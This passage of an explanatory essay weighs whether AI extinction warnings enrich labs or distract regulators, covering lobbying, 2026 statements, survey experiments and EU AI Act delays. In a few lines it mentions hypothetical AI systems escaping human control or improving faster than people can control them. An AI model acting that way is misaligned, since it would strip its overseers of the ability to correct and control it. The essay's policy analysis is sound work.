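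Passing one kind of audit is therefore little evidence that a system would pass the other. Suppose a police force used a language model to turn women's statements into ticked boxes, and the model left out more of what women with poor Spanish said. The developer's safety auditor could do everything right and still miss the fault, because it would arise only at the police station. A bias auditor there could find it, but would have no reason to check whether the same model could break into another company's computers.

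## Do doom warnings serve the industry and distract regulators?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, three of the companies that agreed in 2026 to hire safety auditors, run laboratories whose heads had signed the extinction statement. Critics suspect that such warnings make money for the companies and draw officials' attention away from systems like VioGén. These claims are separate, because a warning could enrich a company without distracting officials, and one made without self-interest could still leave officials less time to deal with discrimination.

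### Three ways a warning could pay

The simplest suspicion is that the warnings are advertising, because a company that says its product might escape human control also implies that it is extraordinarily capable. Evidence for this would include marketing plans that used extinction as a selling point, or investors who paid more after hearing the warning. Without such evidence, critics have to argue from tone. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the best defence against careless or malicious AI may be other AI. Anthropic sells such tools, so fear of careless AI could bring it customers. But someone who sincerely believed in both the danger and the remedy would make the same claim.

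A company might also warn of doom to get rules that it can afford and smaller firms can't. The evidence for this would be lobbying records and draft laws whose costs fall mainly on competitors. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked a US Senate subcommittee for a licensing agency on 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement. This is probably the best evidence of regulatory capture from that spring, but he wanted licences only for models above some level of capability, so OpenAI would have been among the first to need one.

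Finally, a company that is behind may want to slow down whoever is ahead. A sign of this would be a firm that asks others to stop while it keeps building, and Elon Musk fits this well. He signed the pause letter in March 2023, incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada that same month, and announced it in July. A pause on anything stronger than GPT-4 would have kept OpenAI at that level while a newcomer caught up. But Musk had been warning about AI since at least 2014, long before he had a rival product to sell.

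The laboratory heads signed only the May statement, so their signatures are not evidence that they wanted to delay rivals, though the signatures are consistent with the other two explanations.

Many other signatories had no company to promote. Carles Sierra and Ulises Cortés worked at public institutions, Sierra at the AI institute of the Spanish National Research Council and Cortés at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, write that most signatories of the extinction statement were academics outside industry. Brauner and Chan are not neutral, since they helped draft the statement and collect signatures, but anyone can check the affiliations on the list. Academics can also gain grants and attention from a frightening topic, but OpenAI's profits don't explain why a public employee in Barcelona would sign. The companies may still benefit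 from his sincere alarm, and critics often go from saying that a warning helps the industry to saying that the industry is behind it.

### What a motive can show

People usually trust a manufacturer more when it admits that its product is dangerous, because the admission costs it sales. The critics argue that this admission may not cost AI companies any sales. If the critics are right, the executives' signatures are not useful evidence of the danger, but that doesn't make the danger any smaller.

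Suppose a reader puts the chance of a serious extinction risk at 5 per cent. If an executive would be just as likely to sign a warning whether or not the risk was real, the signature isn't evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 5 per cent. If an independent researcher is three times as likely to sign when the risk is real, that signature should raise the estimate to about 14 per cent. A thousand more signatures would add much less than a thousand independent judgments, since many of the signatories have read the same papers and one another's work. Proving the executive's motive wouldn't justify lowering the estimate below 5 per cent. To do that, a critic needs an argument about AI itself, for instance that the systems lack some ability they would need to escape control.

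### Pacing and "regulatory capture" in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political means to "deliberately pace" such automation. They left open when to use those means, so the headline of ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated their request. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and John Schulman, chief scientist of a smaller rival, Thinking Machines.

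The statement gives a little support to the theory that such warnings are advertising, because a claim to be close to automating research would impress investors. It is evidence against the theory that they are meant to delay rivals, because a limit on all frontier development would restrain the signatories' own employers first. But such a limit could also keep today's leaders ahead.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, told Amodei in September that Anthropic and its peers were the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Saunders also mentions an antitrust bill that the laboratories had asked for, presumably so that they could agree on a slowdown without breaking competition law. Sacks's reply is a fair test of the companies' sincerity, but it ignores the problem the employees had described, that a company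 slowing down alone loses its lead to a competitor.

Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks prefers product liability to a system of government approval for AI. Timnit Gebru also wants liability and, like Sacks, suspects the companies of seeking regulatory capture, though the two agree on little else. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks suggested that fears of AI harming people were overblown and "becoming a panic".

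Sacks made a more specific complaint in October. A bill that he said Anthropic had written was circulating in Congress, and it treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier system. Sacks wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). If one chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about seven million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. A well-funded start-up can already pay that, and more will be able to as computing gets cheaper. A threshold that rises over time would meet the objection. Sacks also has an interest here because he invests in start-ups, but that doesn't affect the calculation.

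At the end of November, Amodei set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

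This dispute offers the strongest support for the capture theory. Anthropic is proposing rules for its own industry, and a section of the essay lists what it already does voluntarily towards meeting them. A firm that has already paid for its evaluators loses less than its rivals when evaluators become compulsory. But the plan would also let a government stop Anthropic's own training runs, and the waiting period would hurt most whichever company had the strongest model. Capture requires that a company gain an advantage from the rules it proposes, and Sacks's label establishes only that Anthropic proposed them.

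The plan has also made little headway. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Stanton expects the politics to change when Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) favours regulation but distrusts its sponsors, calling Trump a fool for seeing no need for rules while urging readers not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

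In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement Amodei signed, organised a statement calling his company, Anthropic, "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The signatories objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

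An attack on a company about to go public is hard to see as marketing for that company, so the episode weakens any theory that everyone who warns of extinction is serving the industry. It strengthens the narrower suspicion that companies' own warnings commit them to little, since here people who share the fear say that Anthropic does not act on it.

### The argument from limited attention

The second claim, that doom warnings distract regulators, starts from the fact that officials have limited time. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in the magazine Noema in July 2023 that people also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole society can fix on one subject. That October, Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, complained that talk of hypothetical harms diverts money and "legislative attention".

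*Big bang, low bar* lists the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament among the places where people discussed extinction in 2023. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction. The organisers said that other international and national processes were better suited to addressing bias and misinformation.

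The distraction argument works only if the time regulators spend on extinction would otherwise have gone to present harms. It might instead have gone to other subjects, such as fisheries or tax. The warnings might also increase the attention paid to present harms, if a minister who first hears of AI through a frightening headline goes on to ask what AI systems the benefits office is using.

### What doom headlines do to readers

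In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third 4,800 in the United States. Each participant in a treatment group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. All participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was, or how much it would matter.

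The doom headlines made people more worried about doom, raising their rating of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table below shows the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The last column gives the P value adjusted for the large number of tests, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as significant.

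| Immediate harms: what people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of doom headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
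| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Distraction would show up as negative numbers, and the table has only one. That effect is not trivial, since it is the largest in the table and just misses statistical significance, but it is less than a twentieth of the scale. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in that experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

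The study's design has limits. Five headlines on one afternoon are little exposure compared with months of news coverage. A rating scale also lets people score every danger highly without choosing between them, whereas the argument is about scarcity. Participants in the first two experiments ranked risks too, but Hoes and Gilardi base their published test on the ratings. The participants were also members of the public, who don't decide where to send inspectors. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding from the study that the claim "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes more carefully said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

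*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes the same distinction. It takes the experiments as evidence that doom warnings don't distract individuals, but leaves open how the warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

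Doom warnings may not hold the public's attention especially well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when messages were about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation.

### What institutions did in 2023

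The months after the two appeals offer five kinds of evidence about institutions, none of them strong. The most direct is policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of advanced models, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and transparency. Buolamwini herself called the order "quite comprehensive". But nobody knows what it would have contained without the warnings, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

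The critics also kept receiving funding. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, following a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. It gave DAIR, Gebru's institute, $1.1 million over two years, following an earlier grant of $1 million over three years. In November, ten American philanthropies announced that they would spend more than $200 million on addressing present harms. Foundations may have planned these grants before the spring, so a loss of interest could have shown up later.

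Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after the spring of 2023. A simple statistical model of the search data, meant to separate interest in extinction from interest in AI generally, shows mostly small effects in both directions. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Critics such as Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan gained Twitter followers faster than before. Both measures are hard to interpret because ChatGPT had made everything about AI more popular, and no simple model can fully remove that effect.

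The fifth kind of evidence is an analogy with environmentalism. Environmental campaigners rarely accuse people who fear climate catastrophe of distracting from overfishing. This is the weakest of the five kinds of evidence, because some conservationists do complain that climate change takes all the attention.

According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, members of the House of Lords warned that exaggerated apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though they did not rule out catastrophe.

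Brauner and Chan go further and argue that the two kinds of harm have common causes. Developers don't know how to make systems reliably do what they intend, and competition rewards developers who release systems too soon. They cite an American health program that was supposed to direct care to the sickest patients. It used past spending as a measure of need, so it discriminated against Black patients, on whom hospitals had spent less. Brauner and Chan propose independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, public control over large stocks of computing power, and more money for safety research.

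The audits would plausibly help with both problems, but control of computing power would not. The Dutch tax authority, which Brauner and Chan also discuss, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud with the help of risk profiles, which need very little computing power. Brauner and Chan concede that the work on the two problems "sometimes differs", and where it does, a regulator with one vacancy has to choose which problem to hire for.

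### The test of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a good place to look for signs that the warnings distracted regulators, because the European Commission proposed it in 2021, before the warnings, and legislators finished it afterwards. The proposal already had a category of high-risk uses, and the final law of 2024 kept it. The category includes software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, along with other uses listed in the European Commission's *AI Act*. Providers of such systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight.

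The Council and the Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) presumes that a model can pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the figure Sacks objected to in the American bill. Its developer must test the model, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Systemic risk includes serious harm to fundamental rights, so even this chapter covers more than catastrophe. Legislators therefore added duties for frontier models to the rules for present harms. The large technology firms lobbied against this chapter, which also counts against the theory that they wanted the warnings to bring regulation.

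Later events look better for the critics, because the rules for the strongest models now apply while most of those for hiring and credit software don't. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Those on high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. The Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and it took effect on 27 July. Stand-alone systems, including those for employment, education, credit and law enforcement, now have until 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until August 2028, a year later than planned. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the amendments left the duties on general-purpose models in place.

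*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the legislators' reasons, which were late technical standards, the late appointment of national authorities, and the higher compliance costs that would result. None of these has to do with extinction. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for high-risk standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The Commission also wanted to reduce regulatory burdens to improve competitiveness (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

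The official reasons may not be the real ones. Work on frontier models could conceivably have taken up staff who would otherwise have sped up the standards, but no evidence has emerged of people or budgets moving from one job to the other. The difference in timing could also have a simpler explanation. The general-purpose chapter affects relatively few companies, which can follow a code of practice, and the Commission has not yet requested standards for it. The high-risk rules affect thousands of organisations and need authorities in 27 countries.

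The amending law also addressed some present harms. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It also allows more organisations to process sensitive personal data, under strict safeguards, to detect bias. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects from the opposite side to Galdon-Clavell. He argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only bought Brussels time.

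For people who apply for jobs, the postponement may last much longer than sixteen months. If a company lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the new deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. So a program for sorting job applications that first goes on sale in November 2027 could still be rejecting people years later without having been audited.
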